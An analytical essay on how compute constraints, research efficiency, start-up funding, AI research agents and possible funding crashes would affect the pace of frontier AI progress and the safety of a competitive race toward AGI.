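Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate how much compute each one took to develop. About half could have been developed with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or on no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed hardly any operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's training across many chips, needed a cluster about as powerful as 50 H100s.

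The compute used per improvement grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding experiments that needed almost no operations. If this continues, a typical experiment in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, the experiment would take 29 days. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, it would cost about $2 million, which a well-funded start-up can easily afford.

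The true cost is higher, because Barnett counts only published experiments on ideas that worked. If nineteen ideas failed for every one that worked, and each cost the same to test, the total would rise to $40 million. His figures also leave out much of the later testing of whether an improvement still helps in larger models. And the catalogue covers only models whose developers described their methods, so it omits whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret.

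Counting improvements also gives each the same weight, though the transformer contributed far more than most of the others. The catalogue is therefore more favourable to small labs than the count suggests, because the transformer was both the most valuable improvement on the list and one of the cheapest.

DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 improvements that Barnett lists for its V3 model. He warns that companies tend to cite their own work, so this count may overstate DeepSeek's share. Even so, DeepSeek had much less compute than the leading American companies and still developed several methods good enough to use in a model that performed nearly as well as theirs.

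### Whether small models predict large ones

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI mistakenly concluded that developers with more compute should enlarge their models much faster than their training text, and the field followed them. GPT-3 was accordingly trained on fewer than two tokens of text per parameter. Two years later, researchers at Google's DeepMind found that the model and the text should grow at the same rate, and about 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule. Later studies traced the error partly to how OpenAI's researchers had counted parameters and set up training in their smallest models. The 3.7-fold gain in the MIT group's list came from correcting this error.

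In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that small models can be a good guide to larger ones if researchers tune their hyperparameters properly. These are settings chosen before training, such as how strongly each error changes the model. They trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with many combinations of settings, then checked whether the best results predicted the error of models with up to 268 million.

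With 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no pattern appeared. With 64 the pattern was visible, and with 256 it gave accurate predictions. Small models need this much searching because few combinations work well for them. In the smallest models, 8% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28% in models with 134 million parameters.

A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one chip, so at $3 an hour a full search at that size costs less than $800, which a university can afford. But a model with 268 million parameters is still about 650 times smaller than GPT-3, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate further. Their method also covers model design but not the choice of training data, which may be the source of much recent progress.

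*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes findings from a small network that didn't carry over to a larger one. An AI agent, a model that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, was looking for better image-recognition networks. Accuracy rose by 0.68 percentage points in a network with 5.8 million parameters when the agent stopped blending pairs of training images, but rose by 0.77 points in one with 22 million parameters when it started blending them again. The larger network also had to tell apart 100 kinds of object instead of 10, so size may not have caused the reversal. The agent applied its old settings to the new task and rechecked them only after a person told it to.

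### How well researchers can replace chips

A lab that is short of compute can try to make up for it with better people, who choose their experiments more carefully. Economists describe how far this works with a production function, a formula for how much output a firm gets from its inputs. In a common version, research output (Y) depends on compute (K) and researchers (L):

Y = (0.5K^ρ + 0.5L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

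The parameter ρ determines how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution between them is σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimizes its costs uses about σ% more compute per researcher.

Suppose a lab starts with one unit of each input, which gives an output of 1, and then loses nine tenths of its compute. If the inputs replace each other poorly, with ρ at −1, output becomes:

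(0.5 × 10 + 0.5)^(−1) = 1 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 18%

The table gives the result for other values of ρ. Its last column shows what happens if the lab keeps the same amount of compute and hires ten times as many equally good researchers.

| How well the inputs replace each other | ρ | σ | Output with a tenth of the compute | Output with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | −1 | 0.5 | 18% | 1.8 times |
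| Middle case | close to 0 | 1 | 32% | 3.2 times |
| Well | 0.5 | 2 | 43% | 4.3 times |

When ρ is −1, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double output, because they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and these companies began using far more compute per researcher. If they did so because of the price change, then σ is about 2.6, and a lab that lost nine tenths of its compute would keep 46% of its output.

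But the companies may have bought more compute because their models were growing and each realistic experiment needed more chips. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at about zero when they measured research compute by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the newest models. At that value, researchers can't replace experiments at all, and the same lab would keep only 10% of its output.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. So the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they say the estimate of zero could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio of a third was probably much too low, since most of OpenAI's R&D compute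 in 2024 went to experiments.

Both later joined Cunningham's team, which called their earlier results inconclusive in its paper. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare what they achieve. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

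Until someone does this, the middle case is the most reasonable guess, but the support for it is weak. It is a compromise between two estimates and falls outside both margins of error. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan assumes something similar in his model of competing labs, where quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. He calculates that halving research compute would cut the pace to about 71% of its original level. The same rule gives 32% after a tenfold cut. But Gan chose this rule to make his model run and did not derive it from measurements.

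The formula's equal weights probably make a small lab look better off than it is. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a firm spends its research budget efficiently, each input's effect on output matches its share of the spending. If three quarters of the budget goes to compute, a tenfold cut in compute leaves 18% of output in the middle case, instead of the 32% given by equal weights.

A shortage of compute also limits a lab less if it is content to build small models, because its experiments can be small too. A lab trying to reach AGI first has less freedom to keep its experiments small, unless its idea makes AGI possible with a much smaller model.

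### Start-ups that put research first

Safe Superintelligence is the best-known company to prioritize research over products. In an interview, Sutskever described it as "squarely an 'age of research' company".

Ilya Sutskever's company SSI has never had a small budget. According to CTech, it raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, when it had about 20 employees and had released no models. That is about $150 million per employee. Sources told CTech that SSI was already the largest outside customer for Google's TPUs. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* that Google's parent and Nvidia had both bought shares.

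Sutskever told Patel that the totals exaggerate the gap in research compute between Safe Superintelligence and its rivals, because large developers use much of their compute to serve customers and build products. He was right, but the gap is still wide. The company's $3 billion would have paid for about three months of Anthropic's research and internal computing in the first half of 2026. The same sum would pay for about 1,500 experimental programmes of the size Barnett's trend implies for 2028.

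In July 2026, less than a year after Sutskever said that research was limited by ideas, his company, Safe Superintelligence, made a deal for Nvidia's newest chips. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that the deal would increase the company's compute by an "order of magnitude", or about tenfold. Nvidia also made an investment that StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) called "substantial". The company's researchers may have needed larger experiments than Sutskever had expected, or they may have found something worth building at full size, which would fit his view that ideas come first.

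Thinking Machines Lab took a similar path. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded it in early 2025 and raised $2 billion within months. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adapt open-weight models to their own tasks. In March 2026 the company announced a plan with Nvidia to install at least a gigawatt of computing systems. At about $50 billion a gigawatt, that would cost 25 times what the company first raised, though whoever owns the data centres would pay most of that upfront.

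For companies like these, a small budget now means a few billion dollars, and they are due to get many more chips. Academic groups can still find useful methods with thousands of dollars, or a few million, but they can't build a leading model for that much.

A small lab with a decisive idea would also have to stop richer ones from using it. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that the leaders' secrecy could slow poorer developers' progress, but secrecy could also protect a small lab's discovery. The lab would still need tens of billions of dollars to use the discovery, and investors would want to know what it is before committing that much. Sutskever and Murati could raise their first billions on their reputations. A less famous researcher would have to show results, and the more convincing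 the results, the more a rival could learn from them.

### Whether AI agents make research cheaper

If AI agents can do the work of researchers, a small lab could save on salaries. Suppose it spends $10 million a year on staff and $40 million on compute for experiments. Even if agents replaced the whole staff at no cost, the lab would save only a fifth of its budget. And if the agents came up with ten times as many experiments worth running, the lab would need $400 million a year in compute to run them all.

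The agents need compute too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents and similar tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't have been above 1% at the start, so it may still be small, but it can't grow much further without taking chips from experiments.

Agents also change the result of the substitution example. A lab with human researchers that loses nine tenths of its compute retains 18% to 43% of its output because it keeps its people. If agents do all the research, the same cut leaves a tenth of both the experiments and the researchers, so output falls to 10% whatever the value of ρ. Automation could therefore make research depend more on money than it does now.

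The leaders would probably also get more research from each chip, because they can use their best models before anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index is worth about 15% to 30% more compute for running agents. A lab that relied on open models, which trail by an average of 8 points, would need roughly 3 to 11 times as much compute to get the same work from its agents. The estimate is only rough, because it combines two older studies of different tasks.

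For now, more hardware doesn't always help AI research agents. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), OpenAI's Codex agent did the same research projects on weaker chips and then on eight Nvidia H100s. Automated reviewers gave the papers an average score of 4.51 with the weaker chips and 4.26 with the H100s. Poor experimental design held the agents back, so a lab with better human researchers could still have an advantage. But the test is weak evidence of what a developer could do with better agents and thousands of chips.

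A small lab's best hope is that agents improve their own methods so quickly that progress speeds up without more compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how this could happen as agents take over more research tasks and do more work per chip, but its model doesn't cover a shortage of compute for experiments or training. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They put the gain per point since early 2025 at no more than about 9%, even accepting Anthropic engineers' claim that Claude makes them four times as productive. They think the gain per point is rising, so agents could reach the threshold in the next few years, and the developers with the best models would probably reach it first.

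## What tighter budgets would do to the pace and safety of the race

Suppose lenders and investors kept pulling back, as they did in the autumn of 2026, and developers had to hold their spending at its present level for several years. AI would still improve, because chips and training methods would still get better. How much progress slowed would depend largely on whether developers kept finding better methods once the money for experiments stopped growing.

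### Progress on a flat budget

Spending on a frontier training run grows about 3.5-fold a year. If each dollar also buys four times as much effective compute each year (about 1.49 times from better chips, multiplied by 2.7 times from better methods), the effective compute in a run grows 14-fold a year. With flat spending, it would grow only fourfold.

The slowdown is smaller than those two numbers suggest. Capability seems to rise by about the same step each time effective compute grows by the same factor, so the fair comparison uses logarithms:

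ln 4 ÷ ln 14 ≈ 0.53

Flat budgets would leave a little over half of the former pace, and a year's worth of progress would take about 23 months.

A single cut would delay progress much less than a long freeze. If every developer halved its budget overnight and then went back to growing it 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would stay at half of what it would otherwise have been. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, that is a delay of ln 2 ÷ ln 14 years, or about three months. Three years of flat budgets would cause a delay of 17 months.

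This arithmetic assumes that methods improve just as fast on a flat budget. Researchers find many of those methods by running experiments, and with flat spending their experimental compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include this effect. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments, their equation amounts to:

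growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Eventually, efficiency grows at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of experimental compute. The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for that ratio at OpenAI, so efficiency grows almost as fast as experimental compute.

Physical compute has been growing about 5.2-fold a year and would grow 1.49-fold if spending stayed flat. In this model everything slows in the same proportion, so the pace gradually falls to ln 1.49 ÷ ln 5.2, or 24%, of its current rate. If β is 1, meaning a fixed amount of experimentation adds the same absolute amount to efficiency each year, the pace is 46% in the first year, 33% in the second and 29% in the third.

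Research progress depends on researchers as well as chips. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which people supply about two thirds of the research input and OpenAI's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. The last two rows of the table apply that version to a flat compute budget.

| How efficiency improves | Pace with flat spending |
|---|---|
| 4× a year per dollar, whatever developers spend | 53% |
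| 9× a year per dollar, whatever developers spend | 64% |
| 30× a year per dollar, whatever developers spend | 73% |
| Methods depend on compute | 46% in the first year, 24% in the long run |
| Methods depend on compute and staff, and hiring continues | 33% in the long run |
| Methods depend on compute and staff, and hiring stops | 21% in the long run |

The top rows are probably too optimistic and the bottom rows too pessimistic. Researchers have found some valuable methods with very little compute, but nobody has measured well how far good researchers can make up for missing chips. For a freeze lasting several years, a quarter to a half of the former pace seems a reasonable estimate.

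### Forecasts of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues built their model to forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate. In the model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

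They checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in size. The relation they found implies that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long. It was similar in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They don't consider the check decisive.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that path, AI systems that can do a one-month task half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that can do it 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. If the levelling off is real, the one-week milestone is delayed by seven years instead of two.

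Those dates are already outdated. The report that OpenAI's projections came from put the company's computing bill at $350 billion, while Parekh's figure a year later was about $750 billion, though the two may cover different years. Horizons have also grown much faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which is 17-fold growth a year. If compute still grew at the same rate as horizons, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow 17-fold a year. Its spending has roughly tripled each year, so with cheaper chips its compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year.

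So something besides the amount of compute sped up progress, perhaps the newer training on problems with checkable answers. That weakens the case for a strict link between compute and horizons, and therefore for the longest of the forecast delays. But the new methods might have arrived more slowly on smaller budgets.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, expected limits on compute to slow its growth only "somewhat", because developers would invest more in better algorithms. A developer whose chips are late can do that, but one that has run out of money would have to cut something else to fund the extra research. The paper also expected growth to speed up again once AI systems reached horizons of tens of hours and took over much of AI research. Whitfill and colleagues rule out progress that feeds on itself without more compute,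 so their forecasts would no longer hold if that happened.

### Why the race may already cost too much

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, treats the AI boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. Each firm counts a customer won from a rival as a gain and ignores the rival's offsetting loss, so together the firms invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

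In the model, which uses figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, so $200 billion of every $600 billion would be excess. The ratio rises to about three if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in fewer extra sales.

In the model, large booms end in busts, so a squeeze that cut investment by a third might be less beneficial than it looks. Firms commit money early to get a head start, before they know how productive the technology will be, and only very productive technology can keep the boom going. Debt makes the bust worse because AI hardware is specialised.

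Suppose a data-centre owner buys $10 billion of chips with $8 billion of borrowed money, and the chips' market value then falls to $6 billion. If the lenders want their money back, the owner has to sell. The most likely buyers are other AI companies with the same problem, so the sale might fetch only $4 billion, and that lower price gets the next owner into trouble. An owner who had borrowed only $2 billion could keep the chips running and wait. One firm's failure can also spread through the stakes that AI companies hold in each other, especially when a few firms are at the centre of the network.

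In this model, the efficient level depends on economic returns. Someone who thinks AGI could cause a catastrophe would put it lower, and the model doesn't show whether a bust would make AI development safer.

### Speed and safety when money is short

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, take up the safety question directly. Their firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. The model has three main results:

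- Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.
- Below a critical number of firms, each firm expects to gain from AGI. Above it, firms race even though they expect to lose from it.
- More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Whether they make it more or less dangerous when it comes depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on.

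Firms can have a reason to race even when they expect a loss. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a shared catastrophe likewise cancels out of each side's decision to race.

The effect of resources is harder to see, but a small calculation with invented numbers reproduces it. Take a few equal firms whose yearly chance of reaching AGI is proportional to what they spend on speed. If a firm gives 40% of its resources to speed, its AGI causes a catastrophe with a probability of 20%, and in general the probability is half the speed share. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future by 10% a year. With a small budget, a single firm that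 put everything into speed would take ten years on average. With a large one it would take one year. When each firm makes its best choice given what the others do, the results are:

| Firms | Risk with small budgets | Risk with large budgets | Average wait with small budgets | Average wait with large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 21% | 10.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 6.7 years | 0.7 years |
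| 5 | 27% | 28% | 3.7 years | 0.4 years |

When there are two firms, each expects to gain from AGI, so delay makes it worse off. Small budgets make the wait long, and firms give up some safety to shorten it, whereas with large budgets AGI is close anyway and they can be more careful.

With five firms in the race, each would rather AGI came later. A firm can noticeably postpone the expected loss by slowing down if budgets are small, so it has a reason to do so. With large budgets, AGI comes almost at once whatever any single firm does, so a firm that holds back gains little and gives up the chance to be first.

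Cutting every firm's budget has the opposite effect to adding money. It makes AGI slightly more dangerous if there are few firms and slightly safer if there are many. In both cases AGI comes later, which can matter more than the change in danger. With two firms, small budgets raise the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives from 21% to 23%, but the chance of a catastrophe within ten years falls from 21% to 14%, because AGI often hasn't arrived by then.

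In this calculation the critical number of firms is:

2 + (value of winning ÷ loss from a catastrophe)

If executives think a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, the critical number of firms is 2.1, and three are already too many. The critical number rises to 7 if they think winning would be five times as good as a catastrophe would be bad. Nobody outside these companies knows how their leaders weigh the two, so nobody can say with confidence whether the industry has passed the critical number.

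The effect of the number of firms is also uncertain. Polborn (2025) modeled a race in which the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are possible, and found that adding competitors beyond the first two makes everyone less reckless. A year later, he and his co-authors found that more firms make the race riskier. The two models describe the competitors' choices differently, and no data yet show which is closer to AI.

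Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to being slower and safer, its rivals should slow down as well. A tight budget is a poor substitute for such a commitment because it limits how much a firm can spend, but rivals still can't tell how much of that spending goes to safety.

### What a squeezed firm would give up first

If Anthropic had needed to cut its compute bill for the first half of 2026 by 20%, or $1.79 billion, ending all free use would have saved at most $640 million. Cutting service to paying customers would have been foolish, since it brought in far more than it cost. The other $1.15 billion would therefore have had to come from research and internal use, shrinking them by about 19%. Progress would have been about 10% slower, according to Gan's square-root rule for research compute.

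Long contracts make such savings hard to achieve. A firm that must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it can change only what the chips do for the first year or two. The best change depends on why money is short. If investors have lost patience but customers still want more than the firm can supply, it can move chips from research to paid service within months. If customers have left, chips sit idle, and researchers can use them at almost no extra cost. Research might then speed up for a while even as the firm heads for bankruptcy.

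How prices change would also depend on why budgets tightened. A firm without enough chips to meet demand can charge more or limit use. When several firms have idle chips and debts to pay, each has a reason to undercut the others, because any price above the running cost helps pay the debt. Lower prices would cut revenue further and leave less for research.

Safety work takes only 5% of compute in Gan's baseline, compared with 50% for capability research. Moving all of a lab's safety compute into capability research would raise the pace by about 5%. A firm gains more by not delaying releases for testing. A firm that earns most of its revenue from its newest models, as Anthropic does, loses a lot of income for every week it holds back a finished model, which is hard to bear when cash is running out. A shortage of money could therefore reduce a firm's spending on the race while making it more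 willing to cut corners on safety.

A lab that wants to protect its safety work has to choose whether to take compute from customers or from capability research. If Gan's lab takes it from customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If it takes it from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives, but the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level. Even if customers could later use all the freed chips, the lab gives up less by taking compute from capability research once that research uses more than about 64% of the total. Gan points to one lab that, according to its 2026 accounts, spent at least 73% of its compute budget on something other than serving paying customers. At Anthropic, the figure excluding free use was about 66%, and some of that went to ordinary internal work, so the case for taking compute from research is weaker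 than the 73% figure suggests.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge also depends on the share of compute that safety research gets, regardless of the total. A lab that cut compute for all its research by the same proportion would then learn about safety as quickly as before, while its capabilities advanced more slowly. That seems too optimistic, because safety researchers also need compute to run experiments on large models.

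### A squeeze on everyone and a squeeze that spares the richest

In its 2026 annual report, the BIS compared AI with the canal, railway and internet booms, which ended in recessions when investment fell, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026). Such a recession would reduce even Google's and Meta's revenue, because businesses cut advertising when sales fall.

Budgets could also tighten mainly for private model developers, and less for the largest cloud companies. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that the cloud companies may have strong balance sheets, while the developers' valuations may rest on circular financing and aggressive profit assumptions. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts today's tech giants with the internet companies of the late 1990s, most of which had no workable business. Google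 and Microsoft can pay for AI from other profits as long as enough of their shareholders believe in it.

The richest companies probably couldn't keep raising their AI spending 3.5-fold a year, since some of the largest already depend on lenders. If they could, the frontier would barely slow down, and only their poorer rivals would fall behind. If they could raise spending by only 50% a year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of 14-fold, and the frontier would advance 68% as fast (ln 6 ÷ ln 14).

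Such a squeeze would also reduce the number of serious competitors. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fewer firms with more resources each can make the race safer. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and support the rest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety first, which could encourage private firms to be more careful. But a rich firm may respond to a moderate shortage among its rivals by spending more, as in the earlier example of one firm without a cap.

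Tighter budgets at some developers could also spread across the industry, because Google and Nvidia would bear some of the losses if a developer they had backed failed.

### What happens to the chips

The chips would survive a bust, and their owners would have reason to keep renting them out. If a chip, with its share of servers and cooling, uses 2 kilowatts and electricity costs $60 a megawatt-hour, running it costs about 12 cents an hour. Nvidia's B300 rented for more than $7 an hour in November 2026. An owner who can't get $7 is still better off renting it for $1 than switching it off. If the owner goes bankrupt, whoever buys the chip has even less reason to leave it idle.

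A research group with cash could benefit from a crash. If rents fell by 70%, the same budget would buy 3.3 times as much compute, about the same gain as from a normal year's growth in spending. Some people in the forum debates worry about this because they expect that researchers who stay on after a crash would have cheap chips and less pressure to ship products, so they could explore new approaches, one of which might lead to AGI.

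The discount wouldn't last, because chips wear out or fall behind within three to five years, and chipmakers that had just lost their customers would be slow to expand again. If nobody bought new chips but the old ones kept running, only better methods would raise effective compute. With methods improving 2.7-fold a year, it would grow at about 37% of its earlier pace. If progress in methods also depends on compute, the pace would start lower and keep falling.

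The cheap chips might not go to small groups either. A large cluster is worth most to a company that can train a frontier model on it, and few such companies would have the cash to buy one after a bust. Google, Microsoft or a government could easily end up with a bankrupt developer's machines.

### How much a crash would delay AGI

Some people expect a long delay because they think investors would push companies from research to products in a downturn, a reason given in *Finance and AI Timelines*. On this view, automating customer service pays now but requires different skills from building an AI that can do AI research, which pays only if it leads to AGI.

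Coding weakens that contrast because it is one of the most profitable uses of AI and also helps a developer's own researchers. An investor who told a developer to stop improving its models would also reduce next year's sales. Investors could still force developers to drop research that won't pay off for several years, which may include the ideas needed for AGI.

Investors would also need the power to enforce their demands. At Anthropic, where the founders control most votes, outside shareholders can do little except refuse to buy more shares. That refusal would seriously threaten a company that needs new money soon, but not one with two years of reserves.

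A reader of a newsletter by the writer Benjamin Todd made a more general argument for a long delay. Growth in compute and better algorithms both depend on investment and on people joining the field, so a crash that stopped the flow of money and people would slow AI much more than the dotcom crash slowed the internet. The calculations for flat budgets support this if spending stops growing for years. Three years of flat spending would delay progress by 17 months if methods kept improving at the old rate, and by about 23 months if those improvements depended on compute.

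*Bubble, Bubble, Toil and Trouble* expects a crash to have "at most modest effects" on when dangerous superintelligence arrives. A fall in share prices alone might well have little effect. In January 2025, the large buyers of chips kept spending after Nvidia's shares fell. Even a cut in spending might have a limited effect if growth soon resumed. An optimistic projection was that the models of 2031 would have 200 to 400 times the compute behind them that current models had. A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guessed that a bubble might reduce this to as little as a third of the projected amount. On a logarithmic scale, a shortfall of that size is only about a fifth of the projected growth.

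The two sides disagree mainly about how long a crash would last. Chips ordered before the crash would keep arriving for a year or more, so progress might hardly slow at first. The largest effect would come later, from data centres that nobody started during the crash. If lenders came back within a year, the gap in construction would be small. If they stayed away for three years, developers such as Anthropic could expand only as fast as their sales could fund.
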